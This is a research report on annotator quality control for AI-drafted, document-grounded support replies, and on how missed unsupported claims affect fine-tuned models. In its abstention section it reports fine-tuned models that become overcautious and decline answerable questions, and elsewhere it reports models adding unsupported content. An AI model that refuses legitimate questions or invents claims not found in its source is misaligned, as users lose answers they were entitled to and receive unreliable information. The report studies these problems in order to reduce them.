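Neither IBM project trained a model on its annotators' replies, so the evidence on how missed errors affect a fine-tuned model comes from elsewhere. In a dataset where most replies were unsupported, correcting them cut the trained model's unsupported replies by more than half. But in an experiment with customer questions about a television, a model trained on hand-corrected drafts scored almost the same as one trained on uncorrected drafts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the television experiment probably had far fewer errors to correct and was too small to detect a modest effect.

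### What the loss rewards

Call the reference document D and the conversation C. Fine-tuning works through the target reply one token at a time (whole words will do here). For a reply with the words w₁, w₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | D, C, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigns to the next word of the target, given the document, the conversation and the target's earlier words. The formula does not check that word against the document, so if the target contains an invented word, predicting it lowers the loss.

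In this example, the reply is "You have 30 days, and return postage is free", but the shop policy does not mention postage. The policy and the probabilities below are made up.

| Word | In the policy? | P before training | Loss | Push towards the word (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| days | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| postage | No | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| free | No | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

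Each word has a weight of 1 in the sum, whether or not the policy supports it. The last column shows how strongly a training step raises the model's score for the word. The model already gives "30" a high probability because it appears in the policy, so the step raises its score only slightly. The step raises the scores for "postage" and "free" more because they were less probable given the policy.

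The model can reduce its loss on the word "free" in two ways. It can memorize the claim that this shop's postage is free, or it can become more likely to add a plausible detail whenever a document doesn't give one. The first change mostly affects replies about this shop, while the second could affect replies about any document.

The effect also depends on which model wrote the draft. If it was the model being fine-tuned, the unsupported words were probably fairly likely already, so training on them has a weak effect and the uncorrected error mostly preserves an existing tendency. A draft from a different model can teach errors that the model being fine-tuned would not have made.

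Researchers who know which words are unsupported can change the loss to penalise them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark such words in summaries written by smaller models. Summaries without marks kept the usual loss. In the others, each marked word contributed −log(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives that word, and unmarked words contributed nothing. This loss falls as the marked words become less likely. Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way and tested on summaries of chat conversations, scored 4.75 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.58 when trained on the faithful summaries alone. GPT-4o also scored the summaries, which may favour a model trained on its marks.

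A company could get similar marks from the words its annotators delete, if its editing tool records deletions, as RAGAPHENE does. The marks would cover only the errors that annotators caught, and annotators delete some words only for style.

### Corrected and uncorrected answers about a television

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) used the manual for a Samsung smart TV and 684 questions that people had written about it for an earlier project. They call this data crowdsourced, but it had no human-written answers. For 534 of the questions, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, drafted a short answer from the relevant section of the manual.

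Lewis and colleagues made four training sets from these drafts. They left the first uncorrected. The paper's first author reviewed and corrected the second, Llama-3-70B (a larger model) corrected the third, and GPT-4o corrected the fourth. GPT-4o first labelled each draft as good or named its fault, then rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set.

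They scored the resulting models with FactScore, an automatic measure of grounding. One step breaks a reply into single claims, and another checks each claim against the document:

FactScore of a reply = supported claims / all claims

The published figures are averages over 50 test questions. Three doctoral students in linguistics also rated replies to those 50 questions and to 50 harder ones from web forums, many of which could not be answered from the manual. In the table, "good" includes replies that correctly say the manual has no answer.

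| Training data for Llama-3-8B | FactScore | Unsupported, of 100 | Good, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9077 | 13 | 75 |
| Uncorrected drafts | 0.8798 | – | – |
| Drafts corrected by hand | 0.8810 | 14 | 69 |
| Drafts corrected by Llama-3-70B | 0.8202 | – | – |
| Drafts corrected by GPT-4o | 0.8966 | 13 | 70 |

Training on hand-corrected rather than uncorrected drafts raised FactScore by 0.0012. If a reply contains five claims, one false claim lowers its score by 0.2 and the average over 50 replies by 0.004, more than three times that gain. Lewis and colleagues write that the models trained on hand-corrected and GPT-4o-corrected drafts both outperform the one trained on uncorrected drafts, but the gain from hand correction is too small to be meaningful. The model trained on GPT-4o-corrected drafts scored higher than the one trained on hand-corrected drafts by the equivalent of about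 four false claims.

Fine-tuning did not improve the model with any of the four training sets. The model trained on the set corrected by Llama-3-70B scored lowest, 0.06 below the one trained on uncorrected drafts. Poor corrections can apparently do more harm than leaving the drafts uncorrected, although Lewis and colleagues do not describe what Llama-3-70B got wrong.

### How much was there to correct?

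Lewis and colleagues do not report how many drafts the author changed, but the ratings allow a rough estimate. On the 50 regular questions, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning gave four replies with unsupported content and four incomplete ones. If its drafts for the training questions had faults at the same rate, about 43 of the 534 contained unsupported content and about 85 had some fault. Correcting every fault would then have left about five out of six training examples unchanged.

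The author may also have missed some errors, since nobody seems to have checked the corrected set. One researcher correcting data for her own experiment is a poor substitute for a team of annotators paid by the piece. The comparison can't measure the harm overreliance does, because it doesn't include both a careful and a careless human corrector.

FactScore would also fail to measure some of the benefit of correction, because it counts false claims but not missing ones. A reply that leaves out half the steps for changing a setting can score 1. The students rated completeness, but they did not rate the model trained on uncorrected drafts.

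Formatting can also cause errors in the measure. In one reply with numbered steps, the software separated the numbers from their sentences and produced 19 claims, including "The PIN number is 5." Lewis and colleagues solved this by extracting claims from the whole reply at once, which gave eight sensible claims.

### When most of the training replies are unsupported

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger correction project, with models that are now old. It started from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers from a snippet of Wikipedia. People wrote these replies without a model and often talked about themselves. When someone afraid of sharks asked whether the wizard surfed, the wizard claimed to love it, although the snippet only described the sport. In the edited version, the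 wizard explains that a bot can't surf and offers a fact from the snippet.

Ten trained workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. Three other people then checked 500 of the edited replies, and the researchers concluded that 94.4% of the new dataset was faithful and 5.6% still contained unsupported content. In the original collection, 71.4% of replies contained unsupported content, 20.9% were faithful, and the rest were generic or unhelpful.

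The researchers trained T5, a forerunner of the model in the IBM experiment, on the original conversations and, separately, on the edited ones. Human raters found unsupported content in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's. An automatic detector showed a larger drop, from 46.5% to 4.3%. The detector was trained on labels and edits from the same project, and it evidently missed most of the errors that people found in the second model's replies. A company that grades its model with a detector trained on its own annotations could miss errors in the same way.

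Training on the original conversations first and then on the edited ones gave 20.9%. Unsupported replies from early training therefore did no lasting harm here, as long as the last stage used corrected data.

The improvement also carried over to conversations about films. T5 trained on the edited Wikipedia replies produced unsupported content in 48.4% of its replies there, compared with 68.4% for T5 trained on the film conversations themselves, which were full of unsupported content. A model seems to pick up a general habit of staying within the document or going beyond it, since memorising particular false statements can't explain a difference on new documents.

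*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports that models can produce more unsupported content than their training data contains. T5 produced less, at 55.8% compared with 71.4% in the original conversations.

### Why a small test would miss the effect

The FaithDial figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Editing reduced the share of unsupported replies in the training data by about 66 percentage points and the share in the model's output by about 33, or half as much. If that ratio held for the television manual, removing unsupported content from 8% of the drafts would reduce the share of unsupported replies from the model by about 4 percentage points, or two replies in a test of 50.

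An experiment would need nearly 900 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 12% to 8%. The ratio is only a guide, because it comes from two datasets and an old model, and the editors also changed the style of the replies. Still, it shows that correction could have a worthwhile effect that Lewis and colleagues' test would miss. Airbnb's filter may be a similar case, since removing a third of the writing model's examples left response correctness unchanged.

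In a larger test, correcting a model's own answers did help. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 3,468 general requests. For factual requests, one training set used the model's own answers unchecked. For another, they removed the claims that Wikipedia did not support and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite what remained. On a wide mix of topics, 73.0% of the fine-tuned model's claims were supported after training on unchecked answers, and 79.2% after training on checked ones. On short biographies, the shares were 34.0% and 37.8%.

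Each figure covers thousands of claims, so this is stronger evidence than a FactScore on 50 replies. But these models answered from memory, without a document, and a program checked their claims. The result supports removing unsupported claims from drafts, though it doesn't show how well people would do this.

### New facts are a different problem

People often cite *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) to explain the danger of bad training replies. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions such as where a place is located. They asked the original model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

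The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training they did. When half of the examples were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. A simple equation described the pattern:

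accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on types of questions absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

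Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage with newer models but doubt this explanation. When half of the training facts were new, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on facts it had known before fine-tuning fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When none were new, accuracy stayed stable. They then taught the model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds should do similar damage, but a million facts with realistic names reduced accuracy by 39 points, and a million with codes by no more than 4.

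Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Their remedy, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself, cut the loss from about 15 points to 2. This is evidence against a general habit of guessing when the model answers questions from memory. It is weaker evidence about replies written from a document, where the FaithDial results on new conversations do suggest such a habit.

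Neither experiment gave the model a document, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that most research on new facts has this limitation. This matters for support data because the model can read a company's leave policy in the document, so it can write a grounded reply even though nearly every rule is new to it. Only unsupported claims require information that is neither in the document nor already stored in the model.

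A company that removed every training example containing facts the model didn't know would throw away its most useful examples. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier research in which training on answers the model already knew made it rely more on memory and less on the supplied text. To counter this, the researchers trained mainly on documents that contradict what the model remembers. Customer-support data already includes some documents like this, because one firm's policies often differ from the usual ones.

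Removing unknown claims has a drawback for models that answer from memory. In another version of their experiment, Becker and colleagues deleted every claim that the base model could not recall consistently. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56.2%, but the model refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of four and gave only half as many supported claims. They also report reproducing the effect on hallucination by varying only the share of known claims in the data.

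Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for support replies, which would keep the questions and documents the same and vary the share of unsupported replies in the training set. Without it, a company can't tell how much worse its model becomes for each percentage point of errors that annotators let through.

### Questions and answers both written by a model

Lewis and colleagues got better results when models also wrote the questions. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each wrote two questions with answers for each of 208 sections of the manual, producing two sets of 416 examples, and GPT-4o corrected both sets. The researchers again fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set. The table also shows GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

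| Model | FactScore | Unsupported, of 100 | Good, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4o's examples | 0.9116 | 9 | 78 |
| Trained on Llama-3-8B's examples | 0.9211 | 7 | 82 |
| Trained on Llama-3-8B's examples plus 100 without an answer | 0.9461 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9323 | 9 | 88 |

Some of the gain in FactScore may come from longer replies. On the regular questions, the first two models wrote 47 and 45 words per reply, compared with 29 for the model trained on hand-corrected drafts. A reply with one false claim among five scores 0.80, and adding three true but unnecessary claims raises the score to 0.875 without correcting the false one. But the students' ratings also favoured the synthetic sets, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

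Llama-3-8B learned about as much from its own corrected examples as from GPT-4o's. Lewis and colleagues suspected that familiar wording helps, and tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

For each section of the manual, two fine-tuning mixtures used examples from one of two models, with half of each mixture coming from each model. The familiar mixture favoured examples that were relatively unsurprising to Llama-3-8B, and the unfamiliar mixture favoured surprising ones. On the 534 human-written questions, which the fine-tuned models had not seen in training, the familiar mixture gave a FactScore of 0.9103 and the unfamiliar one 0.8826, a significant difference.

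This gap is more than 20 times the gain from hand correction. It also suggests that rewriting can do harm, since an annotator who replaces the model's phrasing as a matter of taste may make the example less familiar without making it more accurate. Lewis and colleagues did not measure the perplexity of the hand-corrected drafts, so this is a guess. *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025) also found that models trained on their own answers were more accurate on the questions they answered, partly because some of them refused more.

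### Examples in which the document has no answer

Lewis and colleagues made the 100 extra examples, whose correct reply is that the manual does not say, in three steps:

1. They copied 100 random questions from the training set that Llama-3-8B had written.
2. They replaced the correct section of the manual with a random one.
3. They had Llama-3-8B reply from the wrong section.

When the question is about selecting Dynamic mode but the passage is about distorted pictures, the new target reply apologises and explains that the passage contains nothing about selecting that mode. The reply repeats the subject of the question, so a customer can tell that the system understood the request.

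With these examples, 91 of 100 replies were good, compared with 75 for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning. This was the only significant improvement over that model in the students' ratings. But the comparison also includes the benefit of the other 416 examples. The extra 100 account for the rise from 82 to 91, which has a p-value of about .06 on the same statistical test.

| | Without the 100 examples | With them |
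|---|---|---|
| Good replies to 50 regular questions | 46 | 47 |
| Good replies to 50 forum questions | 36 | 44 |
| Unsupported replies, of 100 | 7 | 6 |
| Replies with "other" errors, of 100 | 7 | 2 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the forum questions, as hoped. Surprisingly, replies with unsupported content fell only from seven to six. The largest change was in "other" errors. The paper's example of such an error is a reply to a question about whether the TV has HDR 10, a picture format. The reply begins with "No" and then explains that the document does not mention the format, so a customer could wrongly conclude that the TV is known to lack it. The extra examples may mainly have taught the model to say more clearly when the document does not contain the answer.

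FactScore can't measure how well a model recognizes that a text doesn't answer a question. A reply that correctly explained that a section didn't cover voice control scored only 0.5, so Lewis and colleagues used FactScore only on the regular questions.

Dziri and colleagues saw a larger difference on 200 unanswerable questions. Human raters approved 83.2% of the replies from a model trained on the edited conversations and 33.3% from one trained on the originals. The two models also differed in training method, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

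### How many, and what kind?

Too many examples without an answer can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Before the change, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. This could well be a good trade-off for a benefits desk that can pass questions to a person.

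Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, tried proportions of examples without an answer from 10% to 30% for a system that answers bank customers' questions, and found 22% best. Above 26%, the model refused many more questions that it could have answered. The published counts suggest that 22% is the ratio of these examples to all the others, which would make them 18% of the total. Lewis and colleagues' 100 examples were 19% of their total.

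After fine-tuning, the banking model declined to answer 12.0% of test questions, up from 4.3%. Its average answer quality rose from 5.70 to 6.21 out of 10, but its citation score fell from 80.2 to 73.1 out of 100. A combined measure of whether it answered answerable questions and got them right fell slightly, from 0.964 to 0.936.

Katerenchuk and colleagues paired questions with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the needed detail. These passages are closer than random ones to the shop policy that covers returns but not postage. A random passage is easier to recognise as useless, so a model trained only on random passages might abstain only when the mismatch is obvious. Even so, Lewis and colleagues' model did well on the forum questions, for which GPT-4o had picked the most relevant section it could find.

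Other fine-tuned models have become too cautious, declining questions they could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether RAG systems abstain at the right time, includes two models fine-tuned to abstain. The smaller model's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Before fine-tuning, it had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions it now declined. A company that counts only false answers would not detect this loss of correct ones.

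Whether the training works can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model whose training prompts included, half the time, an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on these questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the prompt after deployment.

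## Evidence from other drafting and checking tasks

Only the IBM experiment has counted how often people keep unsupported content in drafted customer-service replies, and it found about 18 cases. Doctors who answer patients from drafts do similar work, as do assessors who judge whether a passage supports an answer. Studies of these tasks report far higher miss rates than IBM's 13%, but some of their results favour the model's help.

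### Errors that physicians sent to patients

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft the replies. Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

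- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one caught all four errors. Afterwards, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

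These figures imply that at least four physicians per faulty draft changed something but left the error in. As in the hotel example from the IBM experiment, an edit did not prove that the person had found the error.

The physicians' miss rate was at least 65%, five times IBM's 13%. Half of the IBM drafts were faulty, compared with 22% of those the physicians reviewed, and Biro and colleagues suspect that the mostly sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The IBM drafts tended to answer the customer's question wrongly, while the replies about the clot and the sick child were dangerous mainly because they left out a warning. IBM's figure covers only text that people kept from a draft, so it would not include an omission that nobody repaired.

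The physicians seem to have had a draft for every message, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the clot without a draft. The outdated vaccination advice is the most relevant error for support data, because an annotator could catch a similar error by comparing the draft with the current policy.

Reviewers also seem to miss omissions in real use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to count errors in drafts for a live portal, and found 0.69 errors per draft overall but only 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians used. Clinicians evidently avoided many bad drafts, but the drafts they used had relatively more subtle errors, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care.

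Clinicians in live systems often ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three live trials, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts, and in one of these the share later rose to 35.8%. In another trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and wrote longer replies, but their reply time did not change. An annotator who has to turn every draft into a training example is less free to ignore one, so the simulation is closer to annotation than the live trials are.

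### Measuring the corrections a draft needs

The number of edits people make doesn't show how many they should have made. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the second number by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. Their method has three steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for the same content in the draft.
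2. Content in both texts counts as a match (M), and a sentence that the draft lacks counts as an addition (A).
3. Whatever remains of the draft counts as a deletion (D).

The score, called edit-F1, combines two shares:

precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented shop, suppose that the independent reply is "You have 30 days." The table counts each claim as one unit.

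| Draft | M | A | D | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| You have 30 days, and return postage is free. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| You have 60 days. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This improves on ROUGE-L, which treated a change from 60 days to 30 as a minor edit. It depends on the matching model detecting the changed number, though in Seegmiller and colleagues' own data that model agreed with human experts 96% of the time. The score still can't distinguish a false sentence from a true but unnecessary one, since both count as deletions.

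On 100 partly synthetic patient messages, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues take this to mean that its drafts would save about a quarter of the editing. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. Most clinicians' replies are presumably good enough to send, so a low score must often reflect differences in preference rather than errors. Support replies should vary less, because the document determines the facts. A company that adopts the measure could have two people answer the same questions separately to learn what score a good reply gets.

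Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but about 80% of the drafts' content was surplus. Models also tended to answer where a clinician would ask a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while smaller models with a plain prompt did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a case from the same project in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Support annotators also have to choose between answering and asking, as in the example of the bank with several branches.

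The clinicians in this comparison did not edit the drafts, so the comparison shows what they would have written without the drafts' influence. Dartmouth researchers warn that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing a reply, but have not yet timed the physicians.

### Longer answers, and better ones

In *Editing with AI*, the same nine eye doctors wrote answers averaging 90 characters when they worked from scratch and 335 when they started from a draft. They probably would not have written most of the draft-based text they approved.

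Much of the draft content seems to have been useful. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. Of the 144 answers in each group, 14 of those written from scratch were rated harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts. The doctors writing the answers relied on their own knowledge, and one said that when writing alone she always wondered whether she was forgetting something. A good draft can supply what a writer forgets, and it could also help a support annotator remember a condition she would have left out.

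But the doctors also let through advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair, and a doctor who normally says two weeks left it in because it was "not completely wrong". Both answers may be medically acceptable. But in customer support, if a company's policy says two weeks, a reply that says one week is wrong. Annotators who correct only what they strongly object to will let such errors into the training data.

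Doctors took 50.2 seconds on the drafts they edited, about as long as they took to write an answer from scratch. The published averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is enough to read the question and the draft but leaves little time to check anything else.

In a third version of the task, doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. This was slower when changes were necessary, at 85.3 seconds per answer. In five cases the model carried out the instruction wrongly, for example by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

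### Judging support with the model's label on screen

A task closer to checking a support reply comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o. The assessors, trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, read sentences from RAG answers alongside the first passage each one cited and decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

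The assessors made 6,742 judgements from scratch on 22 topics. They made another 4,165 judgements on 14 other topics, where they could also see GPT-4o's label. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer account by the same team, says assessors were to read the sentence and passage carefully and use the label as a reference. The assessors agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72.1% when they saw its label.

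For support data, the most worrying cases are those in which the model finds full support and is wrong. The published figures show what assessors decided whenever GPT-4o's label was "full support":

| Assessor's judgement | From scratch | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 21% | 11% |
| No support | 13% | 13% |

Assessors who saw the label were only about half as likely to decide that part of a sentence lacked support, though they rejected sentences completely just as often. A drafted reply that gives the correct 30-day limit but adds an unsupported offer of free postage is a partly supported sentence of this kind. GPT-4o also makes mistakes with such sentences. Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and judged the whole sentence fully supported.

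### Better judgements or anchoring?

Anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees, would raise agreement with GPT-4o whether or not the labels were right. But a label can also improve a judgement by prompting an assessor to reread the passage. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a "full support" label would give them a reason to search for it.

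Some evidence favours the model. Another human judge, working from scratch, reviewed 537 cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. When the assessor had not seen GPT-4o's labels, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. When the assessor had seen them, the figures were 52% and 37%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the extra agreement might be improvement. Suppose that the further judge is always right, and that showing labels makes assessors switch to GPT-4o's answer in 16 of every 100 judgements, all of them typical disagreements. About five of the 16 answers would have been right before the switch and about eight after it, so accuracy rises by only about three points while agreement rises by 16. In the other eight or so cases, the assessor and the model now agree on a wrong answer.

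The review covered only disagreements between assessors and the model, so it could not find cases where an assessor had accepted the model's wrong label. It also relied on one person, who seems to have been more lenient than the original assessors. This reviewer found full support in half of the disputed cases, while the original assessors had found no support in 47% of them.

The two conditions also used different topics. GPT-4o gave somewhat fewer "partial" labels in the second set. That difference alone would explain only one or two points of the increase, but the topics may have differed in other ways. A better experiment would give the same sentences to assessors with and without labels and have a panel check the agreements as well.

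*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* avoids the first of these problems because people labelled the same 200 quotes with and without suggestions. Differences between topics therefore can't explain why the suggestions moved labels towards the model's. People felt more confident with suggestions, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's and 54 seconds without any. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Suggestions may influence annotators less when they can look up the answer in a document.

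The study also found that a model scores higher when researchers grade it against labels that people made with its help. Gold responses that a company writes by editing a model's drafts can therefore make that model look better than it is.

Showing annotators the model's output only after they have made an initial judgement can limit anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label attributes of speakers in several languages, did this so that annotators would decide independently. The model could still catch omissions, such as when it identified "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as suggesting a vegetarian speaker after people had overlooked it. The order resembles the Formulate step in the IBM experiment, but giving a label takes much less work than writing a reply. A reviewer of support replies could mark each claim as supported or unsupported before seeing an automatic checker's result.

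### Rewriting instead of marking

Reviewers can either mark the faulty words in a reply or rewrite it. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which earlier annotators had marked factual errors. They asked 40 people to correct 15 answers each, giving four rewrites per answer. Any word or symbol that someone deleted counted as hallucinated.

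The table shows how many of these units in an average answer people identified as hallucinated, depending on how many annotators had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 195 | 269 |
| Three quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused than marking errors does. Correcting a sentence does require a person to decide what it should say, whereas someone can mark a suspicious word and move on. But deletions are an imperfect measure of errors. In one of the paper's examples, an answer named the wrong film as a director's first and then described the prize that film had won. The person who corrected it replaced the title and deleted the whole sentence about the prize, including harmless words such as "at the time". A person marking errors might have highlighted only the title and the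 prize.

The measure of agreement has its own difficulty. If k of n annotators mark or delete a word, the score for that word is:

agreement = 1 − k(n − k) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

This score is the share of annotator pairs who treated the word alike. If three of four people delete "free", three of the six pairs agree and the score is 0.5. Liu and colleagues report 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking. The marking score is surprisingly low, since people who marked words by tossing a coin would average 0.5. Perhaps some annotators marked nearly everything and others very little, or the calculation left out words that nobody marked.

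The two groups also worked under different conditions. The earlier annotators could consult only Wikipedia, while the rewriters had either Google or GPT-4o with search. Up to six people marked each answer and four rewrote it, so unanimous marking required more people to agree. If each person independently had an 80% chance of catching an error, all four would catch it 41% of the time and all six 26% of the time. The gap in the table is larger than that, so the number of annotators probably doesn't explain all of it. A fair test would randomly assign the same kind of people to both methods.

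Access to GPT-4o did not significantly change how long the rewriters took or how much they deleted. Rewriters from outside computer science, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 25% more than the computer scientists. Liu and colleagues suggest that they deleted more because they knew more about the subjects of the questions, many of which were about history or art. This modestly supports using annotators who know HR for HR replies.

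Annotators of support data already rewrite drafts, but the contradictory hotel reply in the IBM experiment shows that errors can remain after rewriting. Liu and colleagues found no clear case of someone correcting an error only by adding text. This may be because they told people to identify the errors and revise them directly, while IBM invited people to improve the draft. A company could easily try telling annotators to remove unsupported claims first.

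### Better writing with help, but no test of grounding

Bottona, Penzo and colleagues (2026), in *LLMBERJACK*, found a clear preference for conversations that people had edited with a model's help. Their tool turns branching online debates into conversations between several speakers. Four annotators each edited eight conversations, changing one speaker's messages to fit a required style, temperament and length, such as longer, more formal messages from a detached speaker. For half of the conversations, the annotators could have a language model rewrite a message, then accept, change or reject the result.

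Two evaluators each compared the general quality of assisted and unassisted versions of the same conversations in 32 pairs, for a total of 64 judgements. They preferred the assisted version in 41 (64%) and the unassisted one in 11 (17%), and called the rest ties. They often disagreed. The same edited conversations appeared in more than one pair, so the judgements are not independent. Bottona and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and report no significance tests.

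Assisted annotators also produced text about 83% faster. But for each topic they edited without help first, so they had more practice by the time they used the model. The speed measure is the length of the finished message per second, so it is higher when a model writes long messages.

Evaluators judged whether a turn was coherent and met the requirements, but they had no reference document to check it against, so a model could have won the comparison by inventing a statistic that made a message more convincing. The result applies to tone and fluency in support replies, where a model's suggestions may well help. The comparison did not test whether annotators would notice an unsupported claim the model added while improving the style.

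## A quality-control process for drafted replies

Nobody seems to have tested a complete quality-control process for drafted support replies, so a team has to build one from steps that researchers have tested separately, often on other tasks. The table lists seven steps in the order a team would run them.

| Step | Failure it catches | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen drafts automatically | Unsupported claims in drafts | Sound drafts rejected | Tested on public datasets |
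| Require a source passage for each claim | Claims the annotator never looked up | Time per claim | Recommended, with related tests |
| Plant known errors | Careless checking | Work on drafts that can't be used as they are | Tested in visual search |
| Write some replies without a draft | Harm or delay caused by the drafts | Slower writing | Used in experiments, recommended as routine |
| Have a second person review | Faults the annotator missed | A second reading of the document | Tested on other tasks, with mixed results |
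| Filter finished replies automatically | Faults that people missed | Sound replies lost | Tested at Airbnb, with no gain in correctness |
| Audit a random sample | Too high a fault rate in the finished data | Careful expert time | Standard statistics |

### How many faulty replies remain

The number of faulty replies left after checking is:

faulty replies left = drafts × fault rate × miss rate

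As an illustration, suppose a company has 10,000 drafts, 8% of them are faulty, and annotators miss 40% of the faults:

10,000 × 0.08 × 0.40 = 320

A second check with the same miss rate, if it is independent of the first, leaves:

320 × 0.40 = 128

A fault rate of 8% is plausible but fairly low. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported content to 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. The rate was higher in a financial question-answering service described in *K-FinHallu* (2026). Assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies for errors of any kind, and experts confirmed hallucinations in 224 of the 434 flagged replies they examined. That implies a rate of about 21.9% across all replies, including a few cases in which the system wrongly refused to answer. The 40% miss rate lies between the 13% in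 the IBM experiment and the 65% or more among physicians.

### Screening drafts before anyone sees them

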